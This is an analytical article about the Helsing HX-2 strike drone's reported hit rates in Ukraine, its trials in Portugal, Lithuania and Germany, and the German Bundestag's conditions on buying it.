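Two outings are too few to show much about the HX-2's reliability, but they illustrate how much a success rate depends on what is counted. On the day the reporter was there, the crew tried to launch only one drone, and it took off on the second attempt. The launch success rate was therefore 50% per attempt but 100% per drone. If the crew flew one drone on the next outing, their hit rate was 50% of flights, or 100% if the aborted flight is excluded because the drone never attacked anything.

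The motor failure is separate from the catapult trouble that Bloomberg's sources described, so repairing the catapult would not have prevented it. The soldiers told DW about several other shortcomings but did not want them made public. They were in a support chat with Helsing, whose representatives were due to visit. Karpyuk said he would keep working with the drone and that he thought the Russians had nothing comparable.

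DW does not date Helsing's statement that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. According to DW, in late January a Helsing spokesperson called the first test results "encouraging", and at the end of April the company did not answer a question about the current hit rate. Helsing probably made the undated statement before late April, because it resembles what the company told Bloomberg in January and because Helsing had stopped answering questions about hit rates by late April. But this is a guess, and the statement could date from any time up to publication.

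An early date would make the statement easier to reconcile with the much larger later numbers, but it would not make the January claims more consistent. On 19 January Helsing announced that Ukrainian forces had "successfully tested" the HX-2 and approved it for the front. Later that month its spokesperson told DW that Ukrainian soldiers were testing the drone at the front together with Helsing staff. Armies keep testing weapons after approving them, especially when the software changes every few weeks, but approval here evidently did not mean that the drone was finished.

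### Claims of 70% and 80%

Helsing gave no success rate for Ukraine until July 2026, when Scherf told the New York Times that about 70% of "our drones deployed in Ukraine" had completed their missions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The 'Nameless Drone Factory'*. That wording would include the HF-1. In 24 Канал's summary, the 70% refers to HX-2 combat missions. Neither version makes clear whether a failed launch counts as a mission, or whether a drone can complete one without hitting anything.

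Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade reported a higher hit rate, about 80% of the drones they launched, in a UNITED24 Media video. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises the video without giving a date. The soldiers blamed the other 20% on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss, so the 80% seems to cover every attempt, which would make it far better than any result in the German presentation. They put the range at up to 88 km and described destroying a Russian multiple rocket launcher parked a long way from its firing position.

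The soldiers praised Helsing's round-the-clock support, but they also mentioned occasional manufacturing defects in the propellers and launch mechanisms and asked for a larger warhead, which the company says it is working on. Still, 80% is a round number from soldiers speaking to a government outlet. If the catapult and signal account for every failure, then cloud, smoke and moving vehicles never caused a miss, which is hard to believe after what happened to Black's crew.

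The HX-2's early results were probably not just bad luck. If its true hit rate had been 70% all along, the chance of five hits or fewer in 14 independent attempts would be about 0.8%. Either the drone and its crews improved, or the early results and the 70% figure count different things.

The HX-2 has quite plausibly improved. The presentation recorded missing software, which Helsing could have supplied later, and the HF-1 also got better after a poor start. According to a summary of a June 2026 Welt article, Helsing said it had substantially modernised the HX-2 using combat experience. Different counting is an equally plausible explanation for the change in the figures, because the early ones come from officials' documents and the later ones from the maker and from soldiers on camera. It seems most likely that both contributed, but there is no way to tell how much each did without monthly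 figures for launches, aborted flights and hits in 2026.

### Starlink and demand in late 2026

In October the argument shifted to communications. The HX-2 has a conventional radio link, while Ukrainian forces control some of their drones through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which lets an operator reach a drone far beyond the range of ordinary ground radio. On 14 October, hartpunkt's *Starlink-Beschränkung zeigt die große Bedeutung von „klassischen“ Datenlinks in der Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026) relayed reports that SpaceX had denied Ukrainian forces some kinds of Starlink access, and argued that this showed the value of conventional radio links.

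On the same day, the defence industry source who spoke of thousands of HX-2 missions told Janes that demand for the drone was growing among Ukrainian units near the Russian border, where Starlink is unavailable. According to Rozouvan, the source said that some users praised the HX-2 for hitting targets near the city of Donetsk that other drones could not reach because Russia jams Starlink there.

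The source spoke of "our end-users", which suggests someone at Helsing or one of its partners. Rozouvan's article does not support 24 Канал's claim that the mission count came from sources in Ukraine's defence establishment, which would make it considerably stronger evidence.

The count also starts in October 2025, so it presumably includes the front-line tests, and it doesn't separate out the missions that ended in a hit. If "thousands" means 2,000, the lowest plausible reading, Ukrainian crews would have flown an average of five or six missions a day over the year. At Scherf's 70%, about 1,400 of those would have succeeded. Reconnaissance drones often film strikes, as one did for Black's crew, so the Ukrainian units probably have enough footage to check both the mission count and the success rate. They have publicly shown only a handful of selected hits.

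24 Канал is more sceptical about the demand. It asks in its headline whether the HX-2 is an alternative to Starlink or a marketing ploy, and reports experts' suspicion that Helsing is using Ukraine's communications problems to promote its products. The timing does suit Helsing, but the company can still be right about the advantage, since a drone that does not need Starlink is more useful where Starlink does not work.

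How much more useful the HX-2 is depends on why Starlink is not working. 24 Канал links the demand to a speed limit of about 160 km/h that SpaceX had set for moving terminals. President Volodymyr Zelensky said this effectively stopped Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working against Russia's Shahed attack drones. A strike drone that cruises below 160 km/h could still use Starlink, so the limit alone gives its crew little reason to switch to the HX-2. Russian jamming and gaps in coverage, the reasons Janes's source gave, would affect slow drones as well.

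Where Russia jams Starlink, it can also try to jam the HX-2's radio, which the pilot still needs to confirm the target. The source's claim about Donetsk therefore implies that the HX-2's link holds up better there than Starlink, or at least long enough to confirm the target. That would be a marked change from the lost connections Bloomberg's sources described, and independent test results would be particularly valuable.

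Some of the new demand may also be temporary. РБК-Україна's *Обмежений Starlink для ЗСУ оплачує Німеччина, контракт розрахований до квітня 2027* (2026) reports that Germany pays for the Ukrainian military's use of Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, under a contract that runs until April 2027, and that Kyiv has asked for an end to the restrictions. If SpaceX agrees, Ukraine's fast drones could use the service again, but crews attacking targets near Donetsk would still face the jamming.

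## Trials outside Ukraine and the German army's order

The HX-2 has a much better record away from the front, according to Helsing, which claims hit rates at or near 100% in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of European Union testing in Portugal in autumn 2026.

At a briefing on the drone's development, Köhler would not confirm reported tests with the German forces in Germany and the British Army in Kenya, according to UAS Vision, but he said soldiers from several countries had used the HX-2 successfully in recent weeks. Calibre Defence reports that France is also testing it. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) describes the trial off Plymouth as new because the drone was launched from a small, fast boat. The trial therefore has little bearing on accuracy.

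A perfect score means little without the number of shots. If a drone hits with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent shots all hit is *pⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest true hit rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Five hits out of five are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 55%, ten out of ten with a rate as low as 74%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate as low as about 90%. It would take at least nine straight hits to suggest that the rate under trial conditions was higher than the 70% Scherf gave for Ukraine.

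### Three weeks in Portugal

The Portuguese trial was the second stage of a prize contest, the Sentinel Strike Challenge. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop military equipment, runs the contest. More than 140 organisations expressed interest, according to the agency's *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026). Helsing is one of five finalists and is competing against companies from the Netherlands, Slovenia, Portugal and Greece for €1.8 million in prizes.

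Military users from EU countries judge the drones in the same scenarios, so the contest should produce an outside assessment of the HX-2. The agency expects to name the winners in January or February 2027. Until then, the 100% strike rate is only Helsing's figure, which a company representative gave to Rozouvan. Neither Helsing nor the agency has published the number of shots. The term "strike rate" is also vague, since it could leave out drones that failed to launch or turned back.

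Some of the hits may not have counted in the contest. The European Defence Agency's *Sentinel Strike Challenge* (2026) sets aside the first week, 21 to 25 September, for a pass-or-fail acceptance check, and formal scoring starts only after that. The operational trials were to run from 28 September to 9 October, with a public event on 14 October, so Helsing's "three weeks" probably include the acceptance week. The rules also require winners of the first stage, including Helsing, to get the agency's approval before publicising anything about the contest. Even if Helsing got that approval, it would not confirm that the published figures are correct.

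The rules admit drones with an operational range of up to 40 km, but Helsing advertises a range of 100 km for the HX-2. Perhaps the agency meant the distance a drone would fly in the trial, or Helsing entered the HX-2 with a limit on its range. In either case, the contest probably did not test the drone near its full range.

The conditions Helsing describes were demanding in other respects. Some targets were moving, and jamming removed the GNSS signal completely, both on the approach and at the target. Hitting a moving vehicle under those conditions would show that the drone's camera can do much of what Helsing promises. But Helsing mentions only GNSS jamming. The agency promised "contested" conditions, which could include jamming of the link between drone and operator. Nobody has said publicly whether the organisers jammed that link, which repeatedly failed in Ukraine.

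### Fifteen hits in 17 flights

The best public figures from outside Ukraine come from Project Flytrap, a series of exercises in which the US Army tries out new systems with its allies. US soldiers flew the HX-2 there in May 2026, at the Pabradė training area in Lithuania. Army Recognition reports 15 kills and two near misses in 17 engagements, a hit rate of 88% with a 95% Wilson interval of about 66% to 97%.

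Militarnyi reported five hits in 14 from Ukraine, which gives an interval of 16% to 61%. This does not overlap with the interval for Pabradė, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The drone probably improved between the tests, and Pabradė was probably much easier than the front, but the two hit rates are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

Großwald (2026), a defence news site, counts 17 HX-2 flights among roughly 200 drone sorties in the exercise. If so, every HX-2 that took off went on to attack a target, though the American count may leave out failed launches. Ukrainian crews have not always managed this. Black's crew, for example, abandoned a flight under cloud.

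Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said the HX-2 could find and track targets with onboard computer vision and "fly even under jamming". His account is more useful than Helsing's because he was not selling the drone. But flying under jamming is a modest achievement for an aircraft with its own autopilot and camera navigation, and he did not specify which signals the jammers had attacked. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* calls the Lithuanian ranges the closest peacetime proxy for conditions over Ukraine. That may be true, but the conditions could still differ greatly.

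### What a training range leaves out

Trials are better than the front for some measurements. Observers can count every launch, know where the target was, and inspect the tank for damage afterwards. A crew in Ukraine may never learn what happened to a drone after its video stopped. Trials can also reproduce GNSS jamming fairly well.

Trials are much worse at reproducing an opponent who learns. On a range, the organisers decide in advance what to jam and when, and they have to protect civilian aircraft and phone networks nearby. Russian jamming crews have fewer such constraints. They can also examine HX-2 wreckage, try a different frequency and see whether fewer drones arrive the following week. A drone that does well for three weeks in Portugal could therefore do badly after three months at the front, until Helsing changes the software again.

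Crews on a range also work in easier conditions than crews in Ukraine. They can usually wait for good weather, and no enemy is searching for them while they attach the wings. Their drones have probably not spent weeks in a damp shelter. Several of the failures in Ukraine, such as the catapult faults and the motor that would not start, were ordinary mechanical faults of a kind that rough handling makes worse. A trial could expose such faults if it used drones from ordinary stock and counted every failed launch. It could also place smoke, decoys and burnt-out vehicles among the targets, which would test the target recognition much harder than a lone tank in a field.

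The good trial results are evidence that the HX-2 can find and hit a target without GNSS, but they are a much weaker guide to how many drones a Ukrainian brigade would need to destroy one truck.

### The budget committee's limits

When the German army decided whether to buy the drone, it too had to weigh encouraging trials against bad news from Ukraine. Its purchase began with trial contracts, which became public in April 2025. In February 2026 the defence ministry proposed contracts worth about €269 million each for Helsing and Stark, another German drone maker. With all its options, Helsing's contract could have grown to €1.46 billion.

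German defence contracts above €25 million need the approval of the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The committee approved both contracts on 25 February, but it capped spending at €1 billion per supplier and required the ministry to report back. The cap removed nearly a third of what Helsing could have earned. More important in the short run, the Bundestag also barred the armed forces, or Bundeswehr, from buying series-produced drones until the model has passed qualification. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), citing hartpunkt, reports that firm orders so far cover only the munitions for the qualification tests. The €269 million is therefore not the value of drones Germany has already bought.

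The cap and the qualification rule limit how much money the army can spend on a weapon that might not work, which was a reasonable concern five weeks after Bloomberg's report on the failed launches in Ukraine. They do not restrict how the army may use the HX-2, although German lawmakers had long been wary of armed drones of any kind, as Höller notes. A cap also makes sense for a product that changes every few weeks, since a large stock could be out of date before the army needs it.

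The ministry's procurement office, BAAINBw, defends the purchase by pointing to the design of the contracts rather than by disputing the Ukrainian figures. CPM Defence Network published its text as *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). Development, testing, qualification and preparation for service can partly overlap so that soldiers get the drones sooner, but the manufacturers still have to prove safety, function and effect. The contracts contain exit criteria in case a drone falls short and "innovation clauses" to keep up with technical change. Future users join the tests early so that engineers hear their complaints while the design can still change.

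This is a fair answer to the reports from Ukraine if the army is willing to use the exits. If the HX-2 fails qualification, Germany loses some time and the cost of the test drones, but avoids buying thousands of bad ones. The timetable is the weak point, because the army has already promised the drones to a brigade that is to be fully operational by the end of 2027, and failing a supplier will get harder as that date approaches.

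Buying from several companies reduces that pressure. Besides the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, the Bundeswehr has ordered the FV-014 from Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker (Linnemann, 2026, *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition*). The army can run the same tests on all three and, if one does badly, buy the others instead.

### Live warheads at Meppen

In the week of 9 November 2026, the HX-2 passed a series of live-warhead tests that the Bundeswehr calls the "hot strike" campaign. Much of the testing took place at the Bundeswehr's weapons and ammunition centre in Meppen, in north-western Germany, on a firing range of about 200 square kilometres. The drone had to hit designated targets reliably, and its warhead had to detonate properly and do the intended damage. Photographs show an HX-2 and a Virtus just before each struck a tank.

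BAAINBw's text dates both drones' tests to that November week, but hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that Stark's Virtus had already passed at the end of August. If hartpunkt is right, Stark was more than two months ahead of Helsing at this stage. Rheinmetall's drone will go through qualification later because the Bundeswehr ordered it later.

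The tests provide missing evidence, because a drone can hit its target in an exercise without carrying explosives, and a hit is of little use if the warhead fails. But Höller points out that BAAINBw did not disclose how many shots it fired or what share succeeded. Nor did BAAINBw explain in its announcement how often a drone had to hit to count as "reliable".

The campaign also concentrated on the last part of the mission, from the approach to the explosion. It did not test whether the HX-2 can navigate 80 km of jammed airspace and still communicate with its operator at that distance. Other parts of the qualification may cover this, since the Bundeswehr requires proof that all the components work together. The qualification was still under way on 19 November, and BAAINBw had not announced its completion by early December.

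### The first exercise and the plan for 2027

After the drones passed at Meppen, the army could start training with them before the end of the year. On 22 November, soldiers of Panzerbrigade 45, the armoured brigade that Germany is building up in Lithuania, used loitering munitions in an exercise for the first time. The exercise, Freedom Shield, lasted ten days and took place at Rūdninkai, near the Belarusian border, and elsewhere in Lithuania. Before it began, Linnemann said the plan was to involve about 3,800 soldiers from eight NATO countries and 700 drones of various types.

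Helsing and Stark drones carrying inert warheads hit main battle tanks in Lithuania while the army chief, Christian Freuding, watched, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). The report does not specify the models. Helsing's was almost certainly the HX-2, the only Helsing strike drone the Bundeswehr has on order. A photograph in the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) supports this, since it shows a dark drone with X-shaped wings leaving a catapult.

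The reports do not give the number of launches or misses. The exercise plan included electronic warfare, but it is unclear whether anyone jammed the loitering munitions. Because the event took place in front of the army chief, it was closer to a demonstration than a test. It was probably most useful to the soldiers, who had to fit a new weapon into a battle with tanks, infantry and an opposing side.

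Freuding called loitering munitions indispensable for modern warfare. He ran Germany's arms supplies to Kyiv before he took over the army, so he has had better access than most to Ukrainian experience with these weapons. But his remark is about the type of weapon, and he could still doubt a particular model.

He said the same about AI targeting software. Days earlier, German troops at Rūdninkai had tested Clarity, a Helsing program that analyzes data from satellites, drones and other sensors and recommends what to do. BAAINBw eventually wants to connect the loitering munitions to the army's wider network for finding and striking targets. If Helsing supplied both the drones and the software that picks their targets, the army would find it harder to replace either, even with Stark and Rheinmetall under contract.

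BAAINBw expects the first deliveries in 2026, for training and exercises. These drones will probably come from the batch that the army ordered for qualification, because under the Bundestag's condition they can hardly be series drones unless the HX-2 qualifies before the end of the year. Panzerbrigade 45 is to be the first large unit with loitering munitions, starting in 2027. It had about 1,800 soldiers in Lithuania in November 2026 and should have some 5,000, with 2,000 vehicles, by the end of 2027. Neither BAAINBw nor the army has said how many of the brigade's drones will be HX-2s.
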